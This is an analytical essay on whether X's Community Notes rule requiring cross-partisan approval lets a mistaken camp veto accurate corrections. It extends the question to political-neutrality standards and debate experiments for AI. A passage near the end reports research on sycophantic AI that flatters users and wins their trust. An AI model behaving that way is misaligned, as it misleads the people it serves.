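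Given the evidence about raters, this explanation probably doesn't account for the whole gap. In the 2021 crowd experiment, Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and in the Twitter survey, Republicans found the selected notes less helpful than Democrats did. But neither study measured how people rate corrections of their own side, so they don't rule out that possibility.

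Published notes can also disappear as more ratings arrive. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status, and that notes on posts by left-leaning authors lost it more often. If Renault and colleagues counted notes by their final status, some of the gap comes from these removals. Measuring how much more misinformation one side shares would require fact-checkers to grade a random sample of each party's posts. Still, the 2.3 figure shows that the rule can produce very unequal results.

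### Precision and recall

The vaccine study and the Twitter survey started from notes that the algorithm had already selected or scored highly. They therefore provide evidence about *precision*, the share of published notes that are accurate, but cannot measure *recall*, the share of accurate notes that get published. The table shows how much the two can differ, using 2,000 invented notes, half of them accurate. The middle row uses the approval rates from the example at the start of this section.

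| Rule | Accurate notes published (of 1,000) | Inaccurate notes published (of 1,000) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 100% |
| Require approval from both camps | 380 | 35 | 92% | 38% |
| Require much stronger approval from both | 95 | 5 | 95% | 9.5% |

An expert who checked only published notes would see little difference between the last two rules, although one publishes four times as many accurate notes as the other.

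Precision also depends on the share of proposed notes that are accurate. Suppose that share is 80%, roughly the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with Twitter's early contributors, instead of 50%. With the same approval rates, the rule in the middle row would have a precision of 98% but would still withhold 62% of the accurate notes. Publishing every note would have a precision of 80%. The 97% for vaccine notes is therefore compatible with low recall, and how much of it is due to the algorithm depends on how accurate the unpublished notes were.

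The balanced-crowd experiment avoids this problem because fact-checkers graded all 207 articles, whatever the crowd thought of them. But it tested how well the crowd's average rating could sort articles, and the best cutoff for calling an article true was only slightly above the middle of the rating scale. Community Notes sets a much stricter cutoff, which in the earlier worked example was an average approval of 70% across the two camps. A score can rank accurate notes above inaccurate ones even when most of the accurate notes fall below such a cutoff.

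Recall is likely to be lowest where one camp dislikes the truth. Wojcik and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the algorithm might fail to surface good notes on contentious political topics and, in an extreme case, might work well only on trivial ones, though they had seen it publish high-quality notes on contentious subjects. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reported that notes on such subjects rarely reach consensus.

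## The view that the rule gives the mistaken camp a veto

Critics of cross-partisan endorsement worry mainly that it withholds accurate notes. A camp that believes a falsehood can keep the correction off a post by rejecting it, however good the evidence is. The clearest example so far followed the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2, 2026.

### Zero votes out of 24,000

In the days after the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 late ballots contained no votes for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative challenger. One post, with 4.6 million views, called this impossible and said that doors needed to be kicked in. Renée DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the claim to a delay in the Associated Press's automated feed of vote totals. On the night of June 3, the feed took in about 24,000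 new votes for one group of candidates that included the incumbent, Karen Bass, and another challenger, Nithya Raman. Someone took a screenshot before the totals for Pratt's group arrived sixty seconds later.

Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521), according to the county's official results and several independent trackers. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles, also reviewed the county's records and said that each candidate had received votes in every update. Pratt's supporters had little reason to suspect him of helping the left.

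DiResta downloaded the public Community Notes data on June 10 and found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said the claim was false and cited sources such as the county's results page, but X published none of them.

A shortage of ratings does not explain this. DiResta checked the Pratt notes with NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University tool that separates notes with too few ratings from notes whose raters disagree, and nearly all of them were notes whose raters disagreed. She concludes that disagreement along party lines can work as a veto even over a simple fact-check. The bridging formula allows such a veto, since in its simplified version a note that everyone in one camp endorses still needs the endorsement of 40% of the other.

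The requirement for approval from both camps also applied only to the corrections, and the posts they corrected needed no approval at all. The rumor spread from anonymous accounts to the polling firm Rasmussen, and then to President Trump, without a published note under any of the posts.

The rule also blocked bad notes. Eight of the 60 argued that the claim was true, one of them by putting the odds against Pratt's shutout at trillions to one. X's own AI drafting tool made a mistake under a post with 2.9 million views, where it drafted a note saying that results showed a batch in which Pratt gained no votes, citing NBC News and Wikipedia. The tool had checked that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but not whether Pratt had really received no votes. It later corrected the note, but a system that quickly published any note with respectable sources could have put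 the error under the post with X's apparent backing.

The case is limited evidence because it is one person's reconstruction of one rumor. DiResta does not break the ratings down by camp, so we can only infer that people sympathetic to Pratt blocked the notes. Some raters may have disliked the wording of a particular note, but that would hardly explain why 51 were blocked. The data also came from early in the process. X usually lets a note's status change for two weeks (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo 2025, *Community Notes*), so a few of these notes could have appeared after June 10. By then, most people who were going to see the posts probably had.

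### How many accurate notes go unshown

Critics most often cite a count that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published shortly before the 2024 US election. Its researchers collected 283 misleading election posts for which somebody had written an accurate note. On 209 of them (74%), X's users never saw an accurate note.

X replied that notes have to meet a high standard to be effective and keep the trust of people with different views, and that thousands of notes about politics had met it that year. Both claims can be true even if X never showed a much larger number of good notes.

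The group's own staff decided which posts were misleading and which notes were accurate, which weakens the count. The group was hardly neutral, since X had sued it in 2023 over earlier research, though a judge dismissed the case. Stewart and colleagues misreport the figure as 74% of accurate notes, but the group counted posts, and one post can attract several notes. The count also shows only that the notes were missing, not whether raters had deadlocked over them or had barely looked at them.

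A smaller sample does better on that point. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined the 25 proposed notes about the 2024 US elections that had attracted the most ratings. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, and X had published two of those. Given how many ratings these notes had, the nine unpublished ones were not waiting for raters. The judgments were again the organization's own, and 11 is a very small number. The other 14 notes did not meet the analysts' standard, so many of the most contested notes deserve to stay unpublished.

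The broadest figure is the share of all proposed notes that X publishes. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita that put it at 8.3%. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite the same share for January 2021 to January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. They report that the share fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

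A low share of published notes is poor evidence of a veto, because most of the unpublished notes may be wrong, redundant or pointless. Truong and colleagues also cite a finding that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ended up with a published one. In the campaign group's sample of election posts, the equivalent figure was 26%. The two samples cover different periods, but the comparison suggests that accurate notes are more likely to be published than notes in general, even on elections.

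Publication rates do vary by subject in the way that the veto view predicts. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted part of their data into topics by keyword and found the following:

| Topic of the note | Share published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| Guns | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
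| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Neither party has a reason to defend a fake giveaway, so people on both sides readily approve a note about one. We can't tell from the figures how much of the gap is due to the veto, because nobody checked the accuracy of these notes and people may write worse ones about politics. In the same data, 71% of notes fell on their author's side of the main divide among raters, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The notes X publishes about conspiracy theories also fit the pattern in the table. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, most of them concern fringe beliefs such as a flat earth or a faked moon landing, while claims that the 2020 election was stolen were less likely to get one.

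### Deadlock and other reasons for a missing note

A false post can go uncorrected without a veto, often because nobody proposes a correction. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in the fall of 2024. Five had a visible note, which took a median of 46 hours to appear. About half of the other 45 had a proposed note that never gained enough favorable ratings, which leaves more than 20 posts with no proposed note. The researchers also collected 50 posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% had a visible note and only about 15% of the rest had a proposed one, so most of these posts had no note for raters to block.

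Some notes go unpublished because too few people rate them. Notes in Greek script divide raters less along the main axis than the average note does, yet X publishes 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. Andreou and Sirivianos traced the gap to the number of ratings. The median Greek note gets 19, against 37 for notes overall, and when they adjusted for this, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7%.

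Sparse ratings can keep helpful notes from being published even when no rater is hostile. Truong and colleagues fed simulated ratings into X's published code, so they knew in advance which notes were helpful. In a small test where every rater rated every note, the algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of the helpful ones. When they used a larger set of notes and made the ratings as sparse as they are on X, it failed to publish more than 40%, although every simulated rater was honest. The two simulations also differed in other ways, so sparse ratings may not be the whole cause.

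Slowness seems to be a separate problem from politics. De la Fuente and colleagues found that published notes had a median delay of 13.2 hours on political posts and 16.8 hours on other posts. Contested political notes that get through do so fairly quickly, but these medians leave out the notes that never appeared.

Raters also reject accurate notes for reasons unrelated to their camp. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation by a free-market think tank, covers notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Among raters who marked an AI-written note unhelpful, 50.6% said one reason was that the post didn't need a note, compared with 42.4% for human-written notes. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character under a post that was plainly a joke. An expert grading that note for accuracy would pass it and count it among the accurate notes that X withheld.

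The same evaluation gives the best available comparison of deadlock with a scarcity of raters. X labels notes held back for either reason "needs more ratings", but its data also show which ones its filter for polarized support has stopped. Of 31,464 AI-written notes, about 22,500 carried that label. R Street counted 7,040 that were simply short of raters, which leaves roughly 15,500 stopped by the polarization filter. If that is right, deadlock held back about twice as many AI notes as scarcity did.

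The split is less clear than it looks because R Street describes the filter in two ways. In one passage, the filter stops notes that a sizable minority opposes. In another, it stops notes that only one side has rated, which is closer to scarcity. Nobody checked whether the 15,500 notes were accurate.

### Notes that appear and then disappear

A published note can still disappear, because the algorithm keeps recalculating its score as ratings come in. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. They also looked at the four hours before and after a note first appeared, and found that its appearance immediately raised the number of ratings by 39%. The rise was 17% for notes that stayed up and 90% for notes that later disappeared.

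The researchers then grouped raters by how often they had agreed with the note's author in the past. Raters who usually agreed, and the large group in between, became more favorable after the note appeared, while raters who usually disagreed became less favorable. This last group cast only 7.9% of the ratings in that eight-hour window, but when the researchers reran the algorithm without them, the scores of the vanished notes rose more than those of any other group of notes.

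Chuai and colleagues conclude that ideology or strategy drives most disappearances, and that the quality of the notes matters less. Rerunning the algorithm without a note's harshest critics supports this less than it seems to, because removing them will usually raise the note's score whether or not they were right. Their other evidence is more persuasive. The opposed raters marked down notes that cited high-quality sources, and there is no obvious reason for a well-sourced note to get worse in the hours after publication. Notes on political and health posts also had odds of disappearing about 17 or 18% higher than notes on other subjects.

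Sometimes the post's author organizes the opposition. De la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured. After the influencer asked followers to vote down the note on the post, unhelpful ratings surged within an hour and the note came down. The commentator Jackson Hinkle made 24 such requests in 2024, and half of those posts no longer have a visible note. It is hard to prove that the requests caused each removal, but they show that a camp's veto can come from recruitment as well as from many separate judgments.

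### A few very active raters

The people who cast most of the ratings are not a cross-section of either camp. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi et al., 2026) analyzed about 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that 20% of raters had cast about 80% of them. It estimated raters' politics from how they rated notes on posts by known Republicans and Democrats. The most active tenth split into two distant clusters and leaned Republican as a group, while raters overall leaned very slightly Democratic.

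A score of zero on that measure doesn't necessarily mean that a rater is neutral. About 60% of the notes in their sample were on Republicans' posts, so someone who found every note helpful would look like a moderate Democrat, with a score of about −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, assuming that all the notes called the posts misleading. The difference between the most active raters and everyone else is more reliable than the exact position of either group.

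Nudo and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters. Of 152,565 published notes, 4,587 (about 3%) lost their published status. That is a lot of influence for ten people out of 1.3 million. But these notes lost their status when the ten were removed, so the ten's ratings had been helping them qualify, which is not a veto. Another 7,768 notes stopped being marked unhelpful. Many notes are close to a cutoff, so removing the same number of ratings at random might also have changed the status of some. The experiment shows that the outcome is fragile and that very active raters can change it in either direction.

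Truong and colleagues simulated bad raters who behaved normally until they saw a note good enough to publish, then rated it as unhelpful. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X's code drops raters who often disagree with the final outcomes, and this worked while the bad raters were few. At around 12%, they had shifted the outcomes themselves, so the code no longer dropped them. A real political camp is a milder threat because it rejects only the notes it dislikes, but it is also much larger than 12%.

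### Corrections that the right would welcome

The stalled notes described so far mostly corrected claims popular on the right. If the rule gives a veto to whichever camp is mistaken, accurate corrections of claims popular on the left should stall too. There is some evidence that they do, though it is thinner.

De la Fuente and colleagues' examples of misleading election posts with no visible note include selectively edited footage of Trump, taken out of context. They don't describe the footage further. If the editing made Trump look worse, as the description suggests, Republicans would have welcomed a correction.

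Chuai and colleagues found that notes on left-leaning authors' posts disappear more often, which also fits the view that the mistaken camp has a veto. Most such notes correct someone on the left, and the split between friendly and hostile raters after publication was especially wide for them. Left-leaning raters turning against corrections of their own side would explain this pattern, but so would those notes being worse on average, and the study did not grade them for accuracy.

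The table of topics also suggests that the rule withholds notes that lean either way. On average, notes about guns and about Israel and Gaza drew slightly more support from one end of the main axis, and notes about climate, COVID and immigration from the other. Publication rates were low on both sides, at 11.3% for guns and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza, compared with 8.7% for climate and 6.7% for immigration. Whether the rule withholds *accurate* notes on both sides equally often depends on how often each camp is wrong. A veto available to both camps most hinders corrections of the camp that makes more false claims.

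### Giving some raters more weight

One proposed fix is to give reliable raters more weight. X already does a crude version of this when it drops people whose ratings often differ from the final outcomes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes matters worse because it rewards people for guessing the outcome. Someone who thinks a note is right but expects it to fail can protect their standing by rating it unhelpful or skipping it. In X's data, they found that contributors with minority views drifted toward the expected outcome and that people engaged less with controversial notes.

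One proposed alternative weights people by how steady their judgments are. It gives more influence to people whose ratings differ from the model's predictions in a stable way, even if they are often outvoted. It predicted unseen ratings better than X's model did, and it should protect honest dissenters. However, the test measured how well the method predicts ratings, not how accurate its results are, and a camp that rejects a true claim may do so steadily.

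*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the program switched from majority voting to the bridging algorithm, and finds that the estimated viewpoints of both became less polarized. If the rule teaches people to write and rate with the other camp in mind, the veto should weaken over time. But the conformity finding complicates this reading, because people who are merely learning which ratings are rewarded would produce the same pattern. The viewpoints are also the algorithm's own estimates, and the Los Angeles notes failed years after the switch.

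Weighting raters raises the question of who decides whose ratings count for more. Goyal and colleagues answer that Community Notes pools information and is not an election, and that it is normal to weight sources of information by their record. They give the example of an expert who notices a flaw that most raters miss. The expert's weight will rise once later ratings agree, provided that the truth spreads among the raters. That condition failed in Los Angeles, where the raters still disagreed even though the county's figures were public within days.

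A stronger version would test raters on claims that an official record has settled, and discount the ratings of those who got them wrong. This could break a deadlock like the one in Los Angeles. But someone would have to choose the test claims, and the losing camp would have a strong incentive to call the choice biased.

### A second axis of disagreement

Another repair is to add a second axis to the single line of viewpoints on which the algorithm places everyone. When Andreou and Sirivianos did this, the model's error in predicting ratings left out of the fitting fell by 6%. A third axis added almost nothing. The second axis is largely independent of left and right. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, but they acknowledge that part of it may reflect regional or linguistic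 differences.

To check that the second dimension captured a general outlook and not just the subject of a note, they estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes. The second dimension improved the predictions for both topics, and by more than the first did.

Disagreement on the second axis greatly reduces a note's chance of publication, even when left and right agree about the note. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also barely divided raters on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

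Adding an axis to the model would not be enough to publish these notes, because their helpfulness scores stay low in the two-axis version too. X would also have to change the rule. It could require agreement across either axis, which would publish more notes, or across both, which would publish fewer. Accepting agreement across either axis risks publishing misinformation. A vaccine myth that appeals to people on the left and right who distrust health agencies would benefit as much as an accurate note that appeals to people on both sides who trust them.

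This repair would probably have had no effect in Los Angeles. Andreou and Sirivianos found that disagreement over election notes is almost entirely between left and right.

### Notes written by AI

AI writers might win both camps' approval for more accurate notes by writing them better. In R Street's data, X published 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. The gap was wider for notes on politics, where the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. Every AI note linked to a source, as did 88% of human notes. Raters who disliked a note were also less likely to call it argumentative or speculative if an AI had written it.

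In the field trial described earlier, which compared notes on the same posts, raters with different viewpoints also judged the AI notes more favorably, although a smaller share of the AI notes earned helpful status. R Street's looser comparison covered all human and AI notes without matching them by post, so the AI writers may have picked easier targets. The AI writers could also write only notes that called a post misleading, whereas nearly a fifth of human notes did not.

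R Street's headline figure is that 88.8% of the AI notes that reached a verdict succeeded. This leaves out the notes that the polarization filter stopped, which matter most for the veto. If the roughly 15,500 blocked notes count as failures, the success rate drops to about 26%. R Street does not report the figures needed to calculate this rate for human notes. It concludes that better writing alone cannot raise the limit on the success rate, since the filter stops well-sourced notes that most raters endorse whenever the opposition is large enough. Thirteen of the Los Angeles notes came entirely from AI systems, and none of them appeared.

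The remaining proposals take some decisions away from the raters. Chuai and colleagues suggest that professional fact-checkers lead on high-stakes political posts and volunteers handle the rest. This could have put the county's figures under the Pratt posts within hours. Platforms did something similar in 2020, when they checked claims about suspicious ballots against the official count and labeled the false ones. DiResta acknowledges that many people who saw the labels dismissed the fact-checkers as biased.

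## The view that the rule measures trust rather than truth

Some supporters of cross-partisan approval start from platforms' ballot labels in 2020, which met distrust even though they were accurate. They value approval from both camps because a source can inform only people who trust it, however accurate it is. They don't claim that this approval shows that a text is true.

Jonathan Stray, David Yang, Steven Luo and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (May 2026). They base their account of what neutrality is for on conflict mediation, where a mediator stays neutral to keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have one AI source that everyone trusts than rival sources that each serve one camp. They want some widely used AI systems to be neutral, but not all AI systems.

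They also don't want an AI that avoids changing people's minds, because such an AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. They think better arguments should persuade, as long as people on both sides accept that the AI presented the debate fairly.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, had already proposed a standard he calls *maximum equal approval*. On a controversial question, the AI should give the answer that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. People approve of an answer, in his sense, if they think it fairly represents their view alongside others, even if they would have preferred a different answer. He compares this to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for text that the main participants in a dispute accept as an accurate account of their views.

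The 2026 paper defines the standard in two steps. The first step discards any answer that another answer beats with one side and at least matches with the other. The remaining answers form the *Pareto frontier*. The second step picks the frontier answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

Suppose five answers to a question about school vouchers get these invented scores:

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | On the frontier? |
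|---|---|---|---|
| Case for vouchers | 0.80 | 0.45 | yes |
| Case for vouchers, with one objection | 0.75 | 0.60 | yes |
| Both cases at equal length | 0.70 | 0.70 | yes |
| Refusal to discuss vouchers | 0.40 | 0.40 | no |
| Case against vouchers | 0.45 | 0.80 | yes |

Both sides approve of the refusal equally, but both approve more of the answer that gives both cases, so the refusal is not on the frontier. Of the four answers on the frontier, the one that gives both cases has the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

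Designers could measure the gap as a difference or as a ratio, or pick the answer whose lower score is highest. With enough possible answers, all three methods lead to the same answer. Along the frontier, more approval from one side always means less from the other, so the two scores can be equal at only one point, and moving away from it in either direction lowers one side's score.

### A study of 20 value questions

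The researchers tested the standard on 20 American political issues. For each issue, they chose one survey question, such as whether people favor tax-funded vouchers, and sorted participants by their answers instead of by party. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

The researchers then collected ten questions per issue, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to angry. They generated eight responses to each question, 1,600 in total. Of each eight, five were ordinary responses from five AI models, two argued for opposite sides, and one was a balanced response that gave each side a short paragraph of the same length. Each of the 7,434 participants read four responses and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a scale where 0 is strong disagreement, 0.5 is neutral, 0.75 is agreement and 1 is strong agreement.

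On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides, but 0.60 is only slightly better than neutral on this scale. The balanced response averaged 0.68 with the conservative side and 0.69 with the liberal side. It best met the definition of maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, while no other type of response did so on more than 15%. Responses that argued for one side averaged about 0.75 with that side and just under 0.50 with the other.

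People's approval was, on average, less than 10% lower for a balanced response than for one that took their side. The researchers interpret this drop as a measure of how tempted people would be to switch to an AI that agrees with them. The drop was small on most issues, but conservatives' approval fell 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell 14% on moving money from police to social services. The researchers attribute the larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all.

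Participants who approved of a response also tended to say that they trusted the AI and would use it again. This supports the idea that approval from both sides builds trust on both sides. But they answered right after reading one short response, so the study can't show whether the trust lasts.

The researchers chose value questions and excluded purely factual ones. For example, they asked whether people favor a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. No record could show that one side of the carbon tax question is right, so a balanced response doesn't have to give space to a claim that the evidence has ruled out. A balanced response about Obama's birthplace would have to cite the Hawaiian records in one paragraph and argue in another of the same length that officials forged them. The study doesn't show how people would rate a response like that.

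### Whether approval favors the facts

The researchers acknowledge the criticism that approval is not truth. They reply that most real controversies involve values as well as facts, so few have a purely factual answer. They also expect people to object to misleading or manipulative arguments, which would move the best-approved answer away from the side that relies on them. If so, maximum equal approval would push AI systems toward factual answers. If factual arguments are also more persuasive than the weaker ones presented alongside them, readers would end up with more accurate beliefs. The researchers say both predictions are empirical questions for future work.

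The point about values applies less well to settled facts. The researchers suspect that most factual disputes are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. That describes the birthplace dispute well, since the doubters distrust the officials who keep the records. But their distrust explains why they reject the certificate and isn't evidence that the certificate is forged.

Value questions can also depend on settled facts. An answer about carbon taxes may need to say that human activity is warming the climate. If opponents of the tax approve less of answers that say so, the answer with maximum equal approval may leave it out. The rule can therefore still affect factual claims when it is restricted to value questions.

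The reply's more important expectation is that people will object to misleading arguments, because nothing else in it would make approval track truth. They do, but they also object to accurate arguments they dislike, and an approval score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of objection.

Suppose an answer about Obama's birthplace describes the records and the forgery claim without saying which is right, and gets 0.60 approval from both camps. Adding that no evidence supports the forgery claim might raise Democrats' approval to 0.75 and lower Republicans' to 0.40. The new answer is more accurate, but the rule ranks the old one higher. It would do so even if Republicans' approval fell only to 0.58.

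A better-written correction could still win. Suppose the answer says that no evidence supports the forgery claim, and also explains that some people became suspicious because Obama's campaign at first released only a short version of the certificate. If that version of the answer scores 0.68 with Democrats and 0.62 with Republicans, it beats the evasive answer with both camps, and the rule selects the more accurate answer. The researchers hope for roughly this outcome, which requires wording that states the unwelcome fact without losing any approval from the camp that rejects it.

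Such wordings exist on some subjects. Peng and Grimmelmann describe a published note on a post in which Lauren Boebert, a Republican member of Congress, implied that she deserved credit for a law that funded local projects. The note linked to the official record showing that she had voted against the law, but said she might have worked with local groups. It was precise about the vote, and raters with different viewpoints still approved it.

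Martel and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence that people object to falsehoods more than to unwelcome truths, but its result is an average over many headlines. That average may not hold for a settled claim that one camp rejects, because most of that camp has, by definition, judged the claim wrongly.

The comments in the 2026 study are less encouraging. The researchers used an AI model to sort participants' reasons for liking responses, and 26% of the comments on one-sided responses praised factual accuracy, compared with 13% for balanced ones. But the researchers had told the AI that wrote the one-sided responses to state its arguments directly as facts. Some people may have thought these responses were accurate because they agreed with them, although a one-sided response also has more room for factual detail.

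Research on sycophantic AI, which flatters users or agrees with them too readily, raises the same concern. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants in an international survey about AI mentioned truthfulness more than any other value, but people may still rate a response highly because it agrees with them. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) considered a sycophantic model more reliable and more moral. However, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which very friendly models lost trust by agreeing too much, because people found them inauthentic or manipulative.

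These studies mostly concern personal and everyday matters, so they show only that people don't reliably penalize an answer for telling them what they want to hear. They also complicate the link between approval and trust, because if people trust an AI more when it agrees with them, the trust that follows approval may come partly from the agreement.

Asking people about accuracy instead of approval might not help much. Earlier research on news credibility found that people's ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and honesty move together, as if they were making a single judgment. The 2026 study did find one sign that people can separate fairness from agreement, since they rated balanced responses at most 2% lower on fairness than responses that took their side. A camp might therefore accept an answer that concludes against it as fair, but the balanced responses in the study took no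 side.

### Which mistaken camps count

A mistaken camp influences the answer only if designers count it as a side. Stray's example is the claim that the earth is flat. He thinks it would be tiresome for an AI to hedge about the shape of the earth whenever someone asked. But he would include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them, hoping the arguments for a round earth would prove more convincing. If an important policy depended on the question, he thinks everyone might need to see both cases.

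The 2026 paper suggests a more exact rule based on how many people hold a view. Designers choose a number of sides, and any sufficiently like-minded group earns representation if its share of the population is at least one divided by that number. Suppose 30% of a population believes that Obama's birth certificate is forged. With two sides, the threshold is 50%, so the rule doesn't guarantee this group representation. With four sides, the threshold is 25%, so it does. A false belief can therefore gain influence over the answer as more people adopt it.

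The researchers accept this consequence. They argue that once enough people hold a dangerous idea to create a recognizable controversy, suppressing it is likely to be a mistake, because groups shut out of democratic processes tend to attack democracy. They would make exceptions, such as for views that incite imminent violence. Their argument is a good reason to include a mistaken camp's view in an answer, but it doesn't show that the camp's approval should decide whether the answer says the view is wrong.

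### Corrections that the mistaken camp rejects

Peng and Grimmelmann use a different argument, about persuasion, to defend requiring the mistaken camp's approval. They argue that withholding a correction loses little if the people who believe the falsehood reject it. This is their answer to Alex Mahadevan of the journalism institute Poynter, who complained that the bridging algorithm "basically means there is no fact-checking." They add that plenty of notes do pass, even on vaccines, and that more research should establish how much the rule holds back.

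Proponents of this view are right that an accurate correction can fail to persuade, but not everyone who sees a false post is committed to believing it. Suppose 1,000 people see one. Of these, 600 belong to the camp that welcomes it and 400 have no strong view. If an accurate note persuades 5% of the first group and 40% of the second, it corrects 190 people. The mistaken camp would probably rate the note unhelpful, but withholding it would leave those 190 people uncorrected.

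Wojcik and colleagues' survey also suggests that a correction doesn't need to pass the bridging test to have an effect, since notes chosen by the older 84% test still had about half the effect of those the algorithm picked. The comparison doesn't cover notes that one camp overwhelmingly rejected, which probably have less effect. Still, an unpopular correction seems unlikely to do much direct harm. Peng and Grimmelmann themselves note that the "backfire effect," in which a correction strengthens a false belief, may be relatively rare.

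### What silence costs

Publishing unpopular corrections could still do harm indirectly, by reducing trust in the system that publishes them. De la Fuente and colleagues call this the trust-consensus paradox. They found that trust in Community Notes seems widespread across the political spectrum, even among some people whose own posts have received notes, but they suggest it could decline if notes appeared more often. In a comment to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, they warned that the system may be unable to both address controversial content and keep broad trust.

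The researchers didn't measure whether publishing more contested notes would reduce trust, and their explanation of why people trust notes could support either answer. They credit the trust partly to the context and evidence in notes, which earlier research found people trust more than a bare warning label. Notes on contested claims could provide these too. But the researchers also credit the fact that ordinary users reach the verdicts. If X published notes over one camp's objections, members of that camp might stop seeing notes as the community's judgment.

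About half of the published notes in the study dealt with "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle. A system can earn trust on such subjects without telling either camp anything it doesn't want to hear. That trust is useful because it lets the system warn both camps about fake giveaways and doctored photographs. It would also help with contested facts if people kept trusting the system when it contradicted them, but no one can learn whether they would if the system stays silent on those facts.

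Whether silence is worthwhile depends on how much trust the source would lose by speaking. Suppose ten facts matter equally and one of them is contested. If the source stays silent on that one, 80% of each camp trusts it and learns the other nine. If it speaks, it keeps the trust of 80% of camp A but loses some of camp B's. With two camps of equal size, speaking conveys more in total if more than 64% of camp B still trusts the source. If the contested fact matters as much as three ordinary ones, that threshold falls to 40%. This calculation assumes that people learn whatever a trusted source tells them. Nobody seems to have measured how much trust a source actually loses by speaking.

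People might also trust a source less if they learned that it avoids telling them unwelcome facts. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, whose 2003 paper on mediation the researchers cite, modeled a mediator who cares only about preventing a fight. Such a mediator has a reason to tell each side whatever will calm it, so neither side should believe the mediator's warnings. A mediator who leans toward one side can be more credible to that side when advising it to make a concession. Similarly, if an AI trained only to win both camps' approval tells people that the evidence is balanced, they might have good reason to doubt it.

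The absence of a note can also mislead people, and the more they trust the notes, the more likely this is. Someone who has often seen notes on false posts may assume that a post without one has been checked and found accurate. Readers of the Los Angeles ballot rumor could have drawn that conclusion, since X showed no note under any of the posts that DiResta found.

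## Whether judges in the mistaken camp change their minds

A camp can block a true answer only while its members keep rejecting it. Raters on X read a short note and perhaps open a link, but judges in an AI debate read several rounds of argument from both sides, so the honest debater has more chances to persuade them. If most mistaken judges changed their minds, a rule requiring endorsement from both camps would rarely block true answers in a debate, even if it often blocks them on X.

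### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

The closest test so far is the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, which had 34 mainstream and 34 skeptical judges. The researchers classed judges as skeptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge marked a claim as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either one after each round. The researchers had collected misinformation as well as accurate web pages, so the debater defending the false answer had sources to cite. The judges, who could not consult the sources, then marked the claim again.

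Over 448 debates, both groups improved by about the same amount:

| Judges | Debates | Right before | Right after | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Skeptical | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |

The fifth column shows the share of initially wrong judges who switched answers, and the sixth shows the share of initially right judges who did. Both are calculated from the accuracy figures and the share of all debates in which the judge switched. Skeptics who started out wrong corrected themselves about as often as mainstream judges who started out wrong.

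Judges' initial confidence made a larger difference. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 61.5% of those with confidence of 40 or below switched to the right one, compared with 33.3% of those above 70. People tend to feel sure about questions that divide political camps, so the lower figure probably applies better to those questions.

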